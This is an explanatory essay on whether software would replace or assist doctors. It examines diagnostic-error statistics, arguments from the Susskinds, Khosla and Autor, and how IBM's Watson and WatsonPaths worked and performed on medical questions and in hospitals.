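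In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), a paper based on their book, the Susskinds argue that professions exist because nobody can know everything. Society therefore lets doctors control access to medical knowledge, often exclusively, and in return trusts them to look after it. They think this bargain is failing because so few people can get help from a first-rate professional. If software can distribute the knowledge more cheaply, the reason for the bargain disappears.

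Susskind and Susskind argued that many of the tasks in a professional's job are routine enough for a machine or a person with less training. They expected these tasks to be taken over gradually rather than all at once. A nurse with a diagnostic program, for example, might see patients who would once have needed a doctor. In a 2017 lecture, *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions*, they added that the nurse might be better at comforting people. In the medium term, they expected professionals to move to new kinds of work, such as designing these systems, rather than become unemployed. But in a 2016 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, they predicted that less-expert people, new types of experts and machines would replace most professionals "within decades".

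Many professionals reply that their work takes judgment and that machines have none. The Susskinds call this the "AI fallacy," the mistaken belief that a machine can match an expert only by thinking as the expert does. Richard Susskind made this mistake himself while working on legal software in the 1980s, when he thought that no computer would beat the world chess champion because great players cannot explain how they choose their moves. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second. The Susskinds argue that patients want a doctor's judgment because they are uncertain what is wrong and what to do, so the question is whether a machine can deal with that uncertainty better. They cite a Stanford program that compared photographs of skin lesions with 129,450 earlier cases and identified cancers as accurately as leading dermatologists.

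The Stanford result is good evidence that a machine does not have to reason like a doctor. It is weaker evidence about the rest of a dermatologist's job. Richard Susskind tried to fill this gap in the argument in *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (2018), where he criticized professionals who feel safe because machines cannot do some of their tasks. He had told an audience of two thousand neurosurgeons that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. A machine may never operate on a brain as a surgeon does, but the surgeon will still lose that work if another treatment makes the operation unnecessary. Nobody would hold back a vaccine against all cancers to protect the jobs of cancer doctors.

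He accepted that some ways of working might be valuable for their own sake, though he struggled to think of any. Medicine seems to offer better examples than law or accountancy. A dying patient may want a person to explain what is happening and stay in the room, and a machine could not meet that need even if its explanation were just as good.

### How often doctors get it wrong

The case for replacement also needed evidence that doctors could do much better. Wachter cites autopsy studies from the previous 40 years, in which doctors had overlooked a major diagnosis in nearly one patient in five. Better scanners had reduced this to about one in ten. In the *Fortune* essay, Khosla cites a Johns Hopkins study for the claim that up to 40,500 patients a year die in American intensive care units "due to misdiagnosis". In his slides, *2030*, he writes more carefully that over 40,000 may die "with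 a misdiagnosis", a count that includes some patients who would have died anyway.

Business Insider's article on Watson used a new estimate that doctors misdiagnose as many as 1 in 20 American adults each year. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) produced this estimate by combining three of the group's earlier studies. Nearly all of the final figure came from one of them, which covered about 212,000 primary care visits by 81,483 patients. Reviewers read a sample of the records and looked for visits where the doctor already had enough evidence to make or pursue the right diagnosis but didn't. They found such errors in 20.9% of visits followed by an unplanned hospital stay within two weeks, 5.4% of visits followed by an unscheduled return visit, and 2.1% of the others. Applied to all the visits, these rates gave 5,126 errors, or 6.29 for every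 100 patients. Singh and colleagues then adjusted for the share of American adults who see a doctor as outpatients in a given year, about 80%, and added a small number of errors in diagnosing two kinds of cancer. The result was 5.08% of all adults, or about 12 million people.

The estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. About four-fifths of the 5,126 errors come from the uneventful visits, where reviewers found 13 errors in 614 records, so each of those 13 counts for about 316 in the total. The figure covers a year of care, though it is easy to misread as an error rate for diagnoses, and the rate per visit was only about 2.4%. Still, Singh and colleagues thought they had missed some errors and wrote "at least" 1 in 20, whereas Business Insider wrote "as many as". *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* later reported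 similar or higher rates, with diagnostic errors affecting 5 to 13% of outpatients and 5 to 23% of patients in hospital.

Another of the three studies bears on the claim that doctors diagnose lung cancer correctly only half the time. Among 587 patients with lung cancer, doctors had missed an earlier chance to diagnose it in 127 cases, or 21.6%. That is a bad record, but far below the 50% failure rate in the claim. The reviewers also counted a failure to act within seven days on a warning sign, such as an abnormal chest X-ray, as an error. A simple reminder, which requires no skill at diagnosis, might prevent many of those delays.

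Khosla's evidence on causes has the same problem. He cites a study of diagnostic errors in which 75% involved faulty thinking, most often because the doctor settled on the first diagnosis without considering others. A program that keeps listing alternatives could help prevent such errors. But 65% involved poor processes, teamwork or communication, and many errors had both kinds of cause. Replacing the doctor would not necessarily fix failures such as a test result not reaching the right person.

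### What the conclusion requires

Human error shows that a better diagnostician would be useful. For most doctors to lose their jobs, several other things would have to be true:

1. The machine would have to do better than the average doctor with real patients, including deciding what to look for. Wachter gives the example of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Doctors check for a faint murmur and for different blood pressures in the two arms only if they already suspect a tear, so a program that relied on the routine record would not have those facts.
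2. The program would need access to the data. INFORMS noted in 2014 that most information from patients' visits was still not in digital form, and that hospitals' systems often could not exchange what was.
3. Machines or less-trained staff would have to take over the rest of the work. Khosla cites trials by a company called Lifecom in which medical assistants using its software were 91% accurate without tests or examinations, and nurses could safely treat 75% of cases. These are a company's results for its own product, though they do fit his picture of a small group of doctors handling what remains.
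4. The law would have to let a machine's diagnosis stand without a doctor's confirmation. In 2014, liability and regulation discouraged developers from offering one.
5. Demand for care would have to grow too slowly to keep the doctors busy. The reviewer in Los Angeles Review of Books' *Automating the Professions* objected that the Susskinds treated the amount of professional work as fixed, mainly with lawyers in mind. Medicine has a lot of unmet need, and in Khosla's Indian example the machine treats people who had no doctor to lose.
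6. The best 10 or 20% of doctors would have to keep coming from somewhere. Doctors become experts partly by seeing many ordinary cases, and medical schools cannot train only the students who will turn out to be the best. Richard Susskind acknowledged the general difficulty when he wrote that a new system might need some of the old one to feed it. Khosla's essay relies on these doctors to improve the software but does not explain who would train their successors.

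## The case that machines would assist doctors

Unlike Khosla, IBM's executives described Watson as an assistant from their first health care deal in 2011, and said that physicians would make the decisions. Many doctors agreed, as did Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and the labor economist David Autor, though for different reasons. Arguments about what patients need from a doctor might hold even if machines diagnosed perfectly, but those based on what computers cannot do fail once computers can do it.

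### IBM's position

When IBM and WellPoint announced their agreement in September 2011, they said they expected Watson to be "a powerful tool in the physician's decision making process", according to AFP's *IBM supercomputer Watson to assist doctors* (2011). Manoj Saxena, the IBM general manager in charge of Watson's commercial products, said in MacSurfer's *Seven Questions With IBM's Manoj Saxena About Watson and Cancer*: "Watson doesn't make the decisions. It's a physician's assistant." In June 2013 Martin Kohn said in CMAJ's *The future of health care could be elementary with Watson* (2013) that Watson would "help bring forth suggestions for therapy", from which the patient and the physician would choose. He went further in Bürge's *Watson plays doctor*, an interview that was online by March 2014, saying that Watson "will never replace the physician".

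Kohn used figures to support IBM's usual argument that doctors could not keep up with their reading. According to University of Utah Health's *Could supercomputers like IBM's Watson be a physician's new best friend* (2013), he pointed out that the National Library of Medicine had catalogued 700,000 new articles in 2010, or about 1,900 a day, while a typical doctor spent less than five hours a week on two or three journals. Saxena put doctors' reading time at five hours a month. Nobody could read all the new articles in either amount of time, though most would be irrelevant to any one doctor.

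Doctors have good reason to want help with two million pages of text, but they can't check that help by rereading the pages, the way a senior doctor can check a junior colleague's work by redoing it. In the February 2013 announcement from Memorial Sloan Kettering, IBM and its partners promised doctors a detailed record of the information behind the treatment options. The doctor's control over the decision would depend on how useful that record was, because someone who can't judge advice can only accept it or ignore it.

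IBM's publicity suggested that Watson would do more than assist doctors. The title of the same announcement included the words "New Breakthroughs Transform Quality Care for Patients", although the text said only that the partners expected the cancer product to assist doctors. A 2011 press release claimed that Watson could analyze 200 million pages in three seconds, and University of Georgia's *WellPoint Picks Watson's Brain For Medical Proof* repeated the figure. Such figures encourage people to compare the machine with a doctor, to the doctor's disadvantage.

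The insurance work was also hard to reconcile with IBM's position. HealthLeaders Media reported that Kohn and IBM denied that Watson's role was to replace doctors, but it also said that WellPoint's version might end up "allowing or disallowing" the procedures doctors requested. In that case, Watson would be assisting an insurer that could overrule the doctor.

Kohn's "never" differs from the other claims because it depends on what later systems, or those of IBM's competitors, would be able to do. IBM could decide what Watson was for, but it could not control those capabilities.

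### What else doctors do

Doctors who disagreed with Khosla often conceded that a machine might diagnose well. They replied that diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, and that even diagnosis involves more than matching symptoms to a disease.

Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, describes diagnosis as "eliciting a portion of the patient's life story", including how the illness has affected the patient's life and what the patient makes of it. Diagnosis can take a long time. The doctor asks questions, examines the patient, orders a test, asks more questions, and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether it works. A program that starts from a finished list of facts is used after the doctor has done much of this work. Miller concludes that computer diagnosis should only supplement the doctor's.

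In a *New York Times* article of February 2011, Abraham Verghese, a Stanford professor of medicine who made a well-known case for the physical examination, imagined taking Watson on his hospital rounds. Deccan Herald reprinted the article as *When iPatient gets more attention*. Verghese thought Watson would be a "potent and clever companion". It might find a report, published the night before in a Swedish journal, that two of a patient's drugs interact. It might also link the patient's kidney failure to cases in Buffalo and San Antonio and trace all three to one herbal supplement.

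But he worried that doctors already focused too much on what he called the iPatient, the patient's record on the computer, and too little on the person in the bed. Scans had become so easy to order that doctors were losing the skill of examining a body. He described a woman who arrived at an emergency room with seizures and trouble breathing. Her doctors scanned her chest for blood clots, and the radiologist found tumors in both breasts that anyone could have felt and probably seen. She had been to doctors several times before, and none had noted the tumors.

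The story supports careful examination, but it is awkward for the case that machines would only assist doctors, because human doctors repeatedly missed the cancer and a scan revealed it. It also points to a danger in assistance. If easy scans weakened doctors' skill at physical examination, easy diagnostic advice could weaken their judgment, leaving them less able to catch the machine's mistakes.

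Verghese gave a better example in PBS's *Medicine's Lack of Touch*. He conceded that a scan shows more detail than a hand on the belly, but said that only the hand can find that one spot hurts and another does not. Apart from the information it provides, he valued the examination as a ritual by which the doctor promises to stay with the patient through the illness. Goldberg's *Verghese* (2011) quotes the end of Verghese's article, where he makes up a *Jeopardy!* clue about an emergency treatment "administered by ear", to which the correct response is "What are words of comfort?"

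Treatment also depends on what the patient wants and can manage. A clinician writing in The New Atlantis replied to Khosla that his 15-minute appointment is typical of urgent care, for a sore throat or a small cut, and that most medicine is slower. A better diagnosis will not help a diabetic who doesn't take her medicine. By one doctor's count, following all the instructions for blood pressure or diabetes means doing more than 3,000 things a year. So the doctor bargains, perhaps suggesting water instead of soda or the stairs instead of the elevator. Patients have to trust the doctor enough to admit how much they drink. Sometimes the doctor has to resist a request, such as one from a mother who is sure her child needs Ritalin.

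Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. Kohn told Bürge that the physician must stay in control of the diagnosis and that Watson was not there "to take responsibility for anything". But who is responsible depends partly on the law, which can change. In the same article, Francesco Panese, a social scientist at the University of Lausanne, expected responsibility to spread to the people who enter the data and write the algorithms. He thought a mathematician might one day testify in court about a medical error.

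Kent Bottles, a doctor who taught health policy, thought machines could do some of this other work too. In Healthcare IT News' *Robot, MD*, he said computers would replace physicians as expert diagnosticians and that patients could learn to trust them. He cited a study at a Boston hospital in which patients preferred a robot to the person who prepared them to go home. They said the robot had all the time in the world and did not treat them as stupid for asking questions. The study suggests that patients do not always want a human being, though discharge instructions are an easier conversation than a fatal diagnosis. The patients seem to have liked having enough time, and doctors might also be able to offer that if software took over other tasks. Bottles was not worried about losing his work as a speaker, because people "enjoy and need face-to-face interaction with real people".

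Even when a task requires a person, that person may not have to be a doctor, as both Khosla and the Susskinds argued. Verghese's objection shows that care needs people, but how many of them need a medical degree depends on how much medicine they must know to comfort and persuade a patient. The Ritalin example suggests that they sometimes need to know a good deal, because talking a parent out of a drug requires understanding both the condition and the side effects.

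### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller's views grew out of INTERNIST-1's failure to attract users. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed this partly on an over-ambitious idea of what such programs should do. The "Greek Oracle" is a program that takes in the facts of a case and returns an answer. Shortliffe, in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed a year later, although his own MYCIN was a program of this kind. In his summary of the critique, the oracle made no use of doctors' skill at observing patients and gave them no control over the consultation, in which they answered its questions and then received its advice.

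INTERNIST-1 also offered more help than most doctors wanted. Doctors facing a hard case usually get stuck on only part of it, but a full INTERNIST-1 case took 60 to 90 minutes, Miller recalled, because the doctor had to translate the findings into the program's vocabulary, type them in and wait.

Miller and his colleagues therefore built a different program around the same medical knowledge. Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, ran on an office computer and answered in seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could use it in several ways:

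- as a textbook, for example to find out which diseases resemble gout;
- to get ideas from a few findings (for a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red blood cell count, it listed 135 possibilities, starting with an infection of the heart);
- to test a diagnosis the doctor already had in mind, by listing the findings it explained, the expected findings that were missing, and what to check next;
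- for a full consultation, as before.

Small tools that left the doctor to choose the question and judge the reply spread more widely than "oracle" systems, which were meant to supply the diagnosis. Miller (1994) wrote in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, but that diagnostic systems in general, many of them simple, had become ubiquitous. This fits the critique of oracle systems, although simple tools may also have spread because they were cheaper to build.

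*Jeopardy!* rewards a machine for simply giving answers, and at least one of Watson's developers saw a problem with that. The developer told MD News that the quiz was "question in, answer out", and "we don't really want that for applications".

Khosla's side could reply that a toolkit helps only doctors who know they need it, and a doctor who has settled too early on a diagnosis has little reason to open a program and check. They could also say that the long wait came from old computers and typing in facts by hand, and isn't inherent to oracles. And someone in India with no doctor needs an answer from the machine, and would get little use from a toolkit for doctors.

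### Polanyi's paradox

Autor presented *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) at a Federal Reserve conference in August 2014, the week after Grey posted his video. The paper explains that to automate a task in the traditional way, programmers must understand every step and write it down. But as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." People can identify a bird at a glance without being able to state the rules they use, so nobody can put those rules into a program. This is why computers took over much of bookkeeping and clerical work but left people the work that depends on judgment and common sense.

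Autor then considers the tasks that remain. Most work has several essential parts, so doing one of them better makes the others more valuable. In an example with invented numbers, suppose that patients recover only if their diagnosis is right and they follow the treatment, and that the two are independent. If 60% of diagnoses are right and a doctor persuades ten more patients to follow their treatment, six more will recover. If a machine raises accuracy to 90%, nine more will recover, so the doctor's skill at persuading patients becomes 50% more valuable.

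Autor names three conditions for workers to benefit from automation. They must supply the tasks that the machine makes more valuable, so a builder who can use a shovel but not an excavator will probably earn less. Demand must grow as the work becomes more productive. New workers must not enter the field in such numbers that wages fall. Autor thought professions such as medicine were well placed on all three. Computers would let professionals spend less time gathering information and more time interpreting it, medical spending had risen as doctors became able to treat more illnesses, and newcomers need years of training.

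Someone who expects machines to replace doctors can accept all of this and still doubt that doctors will benefit. A doctor who mainly diagnoses may be like the builder with the shovel. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, quoted in Healthcare IT News, warned people who "do a single thing" for a lot of money that robots were coming for their jobs. Autor himself noted that nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, were increasingly diagnosing and prescribing in place of physicians. But he argued that dividing a job between a machine and a less skilled worker often lowers the quality. His example is a software helpline whose staff know only what is on their screens.

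Polanyi's paradox is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because a machine can sometimes work out the rules from examples. Autor called machine learning an attempted "end-run" around the paradox but thought its results in 2014 were inconsistent, recalling that Watson had answered "Toronto" to a *Jeopardy!* clue about U.S. cities. Some researchers expected more data and computing power to solve such problems, while others thought machines would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. The Stanford program that the Susskinds cited later learned to identify skin cancer from examples, and large language models have since learned many other tasks whose rules nobody wrote down. The paradox is therefore no longer a reliable guide to which tasks are safe from automation. Autor's point about the remaining tasks still holds if doctors have some essential ones left.

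### Assistance as a stage

Khosla expected software to assist doctors for some years before it outperformed them, so Watson's role as an assistant in 2014 was not evidence against him. IBM didn't rule out further progress either. At a later panel, described in MIT Sloan's *Watson chief architect*, IBM's Ruchir Puri said that what AI could not do was still "very big". But he answered "It's coming" when another participant asked when Watson would pass its medical board certifications.

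Assistance is only a stage if doctors' contribution eventually becomes too small to be worth paying for. That could well happen to their role in checking diagnoses. Once a machine is more accurate than they are, doctors who overrule it will often make the result worse, unless they can tell which cases it gets wrong. It is less obvious that the same will happen to examining patients or persuading them to take their medicine. The argument is also hard to test unless its supporters give dates, as Khosla did, because they can otherwise treat any year in which doctors still have jobs as part of the stage.

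### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides expected computers to master more of the medical literature than any doctor could, and neither wanted to remove people from care altogether. Some of their disagreements were about what machines could do:

- Can a machine collect the facts it needs without a doctor's examination?
- Can it learn a doctor's judgment from examples, including how to handle the unusual cases?
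- When a doctor reviews the machine's answer, does the result get better or worse?

Others would remain even if a machine diagnosed perfectly:

- Do the people who examine, comfort and persuade patients need to be doctors?
- Will demand for care grow enough to keep doctors busy?
- Will patients, courts and insurers accept a decision for which no doctor is responsible?

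## Whether a quiz-winning program could do clinical work

Khosla and McAfee both used Watson's win on *Jeopardy!* as evidence about diagnosis. The win is good evidence only if the method that found quiz answers can also diagnose patients. IBM's researchers published detailed accounts of that method, DeepQA, and tried it on one-line questions from a quiz for trainee doctors and on exam questions that describe a patient.

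### How DeepQA answered a clue

IBM's previous question-answering program was among the best of its day, yet it got only 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that a machine would have to answer about 70% of clues, get more than 80% of those right and take no more than three seconds over each to compete with champions. The team stopped looking for one good method and combined more than 100. It stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works in Watson, along with related passages collected from the web beforehand, because the machine could not go online during a game.

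*Putting IBM Watson to Work In Healthcare* (Kohn, 2012) explained part of Watson's process with a clue about Portugal's celebration in May 1898 of the 400th anniversary of "this explorer's arrival in India".

DeepQA began with question analysis. It parsed the clue's grammar and looked for the word that gives the type of answer, here "explorer", and the phrase that the answer should replace, here "this explorer". Replacing that phrase with "Vasco da Gama" turns the clue into a statement that the machine can check against its texts. The team could not simply prepare a list of answers for each type, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 types. About 12% of clues gave no type.

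Next, several search engines ran different queries based on the clue. The aim at this stage was to miss nothing, even if most results were useless. The software then extracted document titles and names from the results as candidate answers, usually several hundred of them. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues. If it was not among the candidates at all, later steps could not recover it. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

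For each remaining candidate, DeepQA searched again, this time for passages that contained both the candidate and words from the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated this evidence. Kohn's example shows why it needed so many. A sentence about a man called Gary, who arrived in India in May after celebrating his anniversary in Portugal, shares most of the clue's keywords but is worthless as evidence. The useful sentence, which says that Vasco da Gama landed in Kappad Beach on May 27, 1498, shares hardly any. To recognize it as evidence, one program has to subtract 400 years from 1898, another has to place Kappad Beach in India, and a third has to match "landed in" with "arrival in".

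Finally, DeepQA merged duplicate candidates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each candidate's scores to rank them. It also estimated the probability that each candidate was right, called its confidence. If the best candidate's confidence was too low, Watson did not buzz in. By 2010 it was attempting about 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right. Out of 100 clues, that is about 60 answered correctly, 10 answered incorrectly and 30 not attempted.

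### Learning which evidence to trust

The ranking depended on how much weight each score received. Suppose DeepQA had only two scoring programs, one for shared words and one for dates, and Gary scored 0.9 and 0 while Vasco da Gama scored 0.4 and 1. If shared words counted for 80% of the total and dates for 20%, Gary would win by 0.72 to 0.52. If the weights were 30% and 70%, da Gama would win by 0.82 to 0.27.

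A learning program, rather than the team, set the real weights. The team ran the system on past questions with known answers, and the program found which patterns of scores usually accompanied a right answer. Puzzles and plain factual clues had separate sets of weights, because the evidence that settles one kind may be little use for the other.

This elegant solution made Watson depend on having many old questions that resembled the new ones. Ferrucci and Brown's team tested DeepQA on questions from TREC, a research competition in finding information. These were also factual questions, worded more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 DeepQA got more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues right when it had to answer all of them, but only about 35% of the TREC questions. After the team added some components made for TREC and retrained the weights on TREC questions, its TREC score rose to more than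 60%. The experiment shows that the design could move to a new subject within weeks, but needed examples from that subject.

The quiz version of Watson required a "history of questions and answers," according to IBM's own list in *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012). In *AdaptWatson*, Ferrucci and Brown (2012) describe the work needed to adapt the system to a new field. Engineers train the system and run it on questions it has not seen. Experts in the field then check the results, because Watson may find a correct answer that the answer key lacks. Researchers sort the errors into groups, estimate how much fixing each group would help, write new programs for the most promising ones and start again. Ferrucci and Brown warned that without enough data it was "very hard, if not impossible" to develop methods that would work across the field.

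### The medical version

*Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) set out the team's plan for medicine and reported the first results. The team proposed clinical decision support rather than an automatic doctor. The system would let a doctor explore many possible explanations and the evidence for each, and would point out missing information.

Eliot Siegel, a radiologist in Baltimore who worked with IBM on the project, described how Watson would take in a patient's case and produce a ranked list of possible diseases, scoring each against separate kinds of evidence, such as symptoms, family history and current drugs. He thought this was a real advance on MYCIN, which used if-then rules. A system of that kind needs facts that match its rules exactly, and people have to write and update all the rules. DeepQA, the software behind Watson, could use the text of a new textbook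 edition without anyone turning it into rules first.

According to slides published by NIST, the American standards agency, the team adapted Watson to medicine in three ways. It added medical texts, including the *Merck Manual* and several publications of the American College of Physicians. It retrained the weights on medical questions. It also wrote new programs for analyzing questions, generating candidates and scoring evidence in medicine, using a standard dictionary of medical terms.

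The team trained Watson on 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a contest similar to *Jeopardy!* that the American College of Physicians holds for trainees. They then tested it on 188 other questions from the contest. One sample question was which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease. The answer is the APC gene.

William Hersh, who had studied search systems for more than two decades, reviewed the results in Informatics Professor's *What is a Thinking Informatician to Think of IBM's Watson?* (2013). The main measure was how often the right answer appeared anywhere in Watson's first ten answers. This rose from 49% of the questions before adaptation to 77% afterwards, or about 145 of the 188. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. This is an easier standard than the quiz, where Watson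 had one try. A doctor who used the list would still have to pick the right answer from ten, and nearly a quarter of the time it would not be there.

Hersh was glad that IBM had published a proper test, but he had three complaints. The team had not compared Watson with any other search system, and when Hersh typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the answer came up at the top each time. The team also had not published the 188 test questions, or tried Watson with doctors at work to find out whether they learned anything new or changed a decision. Three sample questions do not prove that Google would have matched Watson on the rest, but they suggest that the test was mostly about looking up facts, which Watson already did well.

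### One disease as a clue and as a patient

Another Doctor's Dilemma question asks for the syndrome characterized by joint pain, abdominal pain, "palpable purpura" and "a nephritic sediment". Palpable purpura are raised purple spots on the skin, and a nephritic sediment is material in the urine that indicates kidney inflammation. The answer is Henoch-Schönlein purpura, an inflammation of small blood vessels.

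This question suits DeepQA very well. The answer type is "syndrome". All four findings are true and belong to the same disease, and the question uses textbook wording. A search for these findings should find a passage describing the disease, probably under a heading with its name. The scoring programs then have plenty to match, and few other diseases fit all four findings.

A man of 40 might have the same disease but no diagnosis. His knees ache, and his family doctor writes "arthralgia, prob. overuse". A week later he goes to an emergency room with cramps, where a doctor records "abd pain" and decides he has a stomach infection. By then he is also taking penicillin for a sore throat. A nurse notices a rash on his legs, and someone adds a penicillin allergy to his list of problems. By the next morning nobody has tested his urine, and a junior doctor copies an earlier examination, including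 the words "skin normal", into the new note.

Two of the four findings are therefore in the record, under different names and from different visits. The third is recorded vaguely, with a wrong explanation and a note that contradicts it. The fourth is missing. The record also contains two mistaken diagnoses and perhaps years of unrelated notes.

IBM's team examined the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose system had a very good reputation. According to the NIST slides, doctors had copied and pasted so much that many notes repeated one another. They misspelled words and abbreviated them inconsistently. Any doctor could add to a patient's problem list, but few ever removed anything, so the lists often contradicted themselves. The system could not search a patient's notes for the word "rash". The Watson developers were surprised at how primitive all this was.

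DeepQA has trouble with this patient at its first step, question analysis, because nobody has written the clue. A doctor can type "What disease does this patient have?", but that supplies only the answer type and none of the facts that would narrow the search. To write the clue itself, the software would have to choose a few facts from hundreds, recognize that the knees, the cramps and the rash may have one cause, and decide whether to rely on the nurse or the copied note.

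The later steps can use only the facts in the clue. If it contains joint pain, a rash and penicillin, the search will find passages about allergic reactions to drugs, which can cause both symptoms, and the scoring programs will find good support for that diagnosis. Henoch-Schönlein purpura may still be among the candidates, but without the urine result, some of the best evidence for it is missing. The confidence figure also becomes unreliable, because DeepQA learned its weights from questions whose writers had included each fact because it was true and helped to identify the answer. A confidence of 80% would not necessarily mean that Watson was right in 80% of cases like this one.

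A good doctor would look at the man's legs, press on the spots to see whether they faded, and send a urine sample to the laboratory. The quiz version of DeepQA had no step for getting another fact, since a *Jeopardy!* contestant cannot ask for one. Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM therefore wanted the medical version to identify missing information and alert the doctor. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) reported another sensible change, which was to have Watson show less likely diagnoses as well as its top one. But a prompt to test this patient's urine would be more useful than any ranking of diagnoses.

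Some of the quiz software carried over. Kohn said the programs for comparing dates could help establish the order in which symptoms appeared. IBM could rework the geography programs to follow a pain that started in the fingertips and moved up the arm. It needed new programs to match patients' words with medical terms, such as "dry mouth" with "xerostomia". But much of this software helps DeepQA weigh evidence once it already has the right facts.

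Watson's 2013 results at Sloan Kettering fit this explanation, since it did much better when people picked the key facts out of the records for it.

### Exam questions about patients

Some of the same IBM researchers built a second system, WatsonPaths, to deal with part of this problem. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue is usually stated in a single document, whereas a question about a patient may require combining facts from several. IBM had issued an earlier version of the paper in September 2014, the month after Grey's video.

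WatsonPaths split a case into separate facts and sent Watson a series of small questions about them. In one exam question, a 63-year-old has a trembling hand, an expressionless face and difficulty walking, and the test-taker must identify the affected part of the nervous system. The first question sent to Watson was which disease causes these signs, and the answers included Parkinson's disease. WatsonPaths then worked backward from the answer options, with questions such as which disease affects the substantia nigra, a small region of the brain. That also led to Parkinson's disease, which connected the patient's signs to the substantia nigra.

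It combined the answers by treating each finding as an independent reason to suspect a disease. If the tremor suggests Parkinson's with a strength of 0.8 and the difficulty walking with a strength of 0.4, the probability of Parkinson's is 1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.4) = 0.88. If the link from Parkinson's to the substantia nigra has a strength of 0.9, the probability that the substantia nigra is the answer is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79. Lally and colleagues admitted that this method is often too simple. Fever is a sign of Lyme disease, for example, but it has so many other causes that it is a poor reason to suspect the disease.

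They tested three systems on 500 multiple-choice questions from books that prepare students for medical exams. Guessing would have produced about 20% right answers.

| System | All 500 questions | The 156 questions that asked for a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Watson did well on short questions in which one phrase pointed strongly to the right disease. It did worse when a second fact ruled out the obvious answer, or when the question contained a lot of irrelevant detail. WatsonPaths did better on both kinds but still got more than half of the questions wrong.

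The exam questions were also much easier to read than real records. Each fits in a paragraph, its facts are true, and one of the five or so options is correct. Even so, the part of WatsonPaths that picked out the facts found only 65% of the important items, and 29% of what it picked out was wrong.

### Whether diagnosis is easier than *Jeopardy!*

Khosla's claim that 90% of diagnosis is easier than *Jeopardy!* does not fit these results. By 2010, DeepQA was right at least two-thirds of the time when it had to answer every quiz clue, with no options to choose from. The medical version answered 54% of the exam's diagnosis questions correctly, even though they were multiple choice. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but diagnosis was plainly harder for this software, even after someone else had examined the patient and written up the case.

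Khosla could reasonably answer that exams are full of unusual cases and that he meant routine appointments. The exam results do not refute this. But if most diagnosis is that simple, a much more basic program could do it, so Watson is the wrong evidence for his claim. The hard part would still be recognizing the rare cough that is a sign of serious illness.

He also argued, correctly, that experts had once thought *Jeopardy!* too hard for a computer, but experts have overestimated computers at least as often. Society of Hospital Medicine's *What is… Wegener’s Granulomatosis?* reports that the artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon made an optimistic prediction about computer chess in 1957, four decades before Deep Blue, and that computer scientists had believed for 40 years that a first-rate diagnostic program was close. This record suggests that people are poor judges of which tasks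 will be hard for computers, which is a reason to test each task separately.

None of this shows that computers can't diagnose patients. DeepQA did poorly because its designers built it to find a stated fact, using a chain of separate programs in which one early mistake could spoil every later step. A large language model is instead a single network, trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. It produces an answer from all its input, without fixed stages for search, scoring and ranking.

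### Ferrucci's warning

Ferrucci had told IBM much of this himself. In *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, a July 2021 *New York Times* article, Steve Lohr reported that Ferrucci had warned colleagues after the *Jeopardy!* match to be careful about what they promised. Ferrucci explained that his team had designed Watson to recognize word patterns and predict the answers to trivia questions. He said it was not a general answering machine ready for commercial use, and it might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds. The business side listened politely but did little, and Ferrucci left IBM in 2012.

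Ferrucci was speaking ten years later, after the outcome was known, and may have remembered his doubts more clearly than his hopes. But his December 2011 report with Brown supports his account, stating that adapting Watson to a new field "requires inventing new technologies" for problems with no straightforward solution. Neither his later account nor the report suggests that he thought medicine was out of reach. His 2013 paper argues that it was worth attempting, but he objected to selling a research project as a finished product.

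At least one of IBM's first medical customers seems to have understood the difference between winning a quiz and doing clinical work. Ari Caroline of Memorial Sloan Kettering told an Aventine podcast that the hospital did not expect Watson to be "plug and play" in cancer research and had proposed a joint research project instead. Ferrucci and IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, came to the first meeting. Caroline recalled that the first warning signs appeared there.

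## What hospitals got from Watson

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology around 2014, and by September 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. The fullest account of what they received is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of an investigation that the medical news site STAT published that month. STAT's reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and others, and watched doctors train and use the system.

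### From a patient's details to a ranked list

The system needed facts about each patient, such as the type of cancer and how far it had spread. A hospital could either link Watson to its electronic health records, which was expensive, or have someone type in the facts. IBM said the software could extract much of the text in a record, but a clinician had to verify the result. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two American hospitals that had adopted the product, nurse Jean Thompson spent about 90 minutes a week entering data. She then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson".

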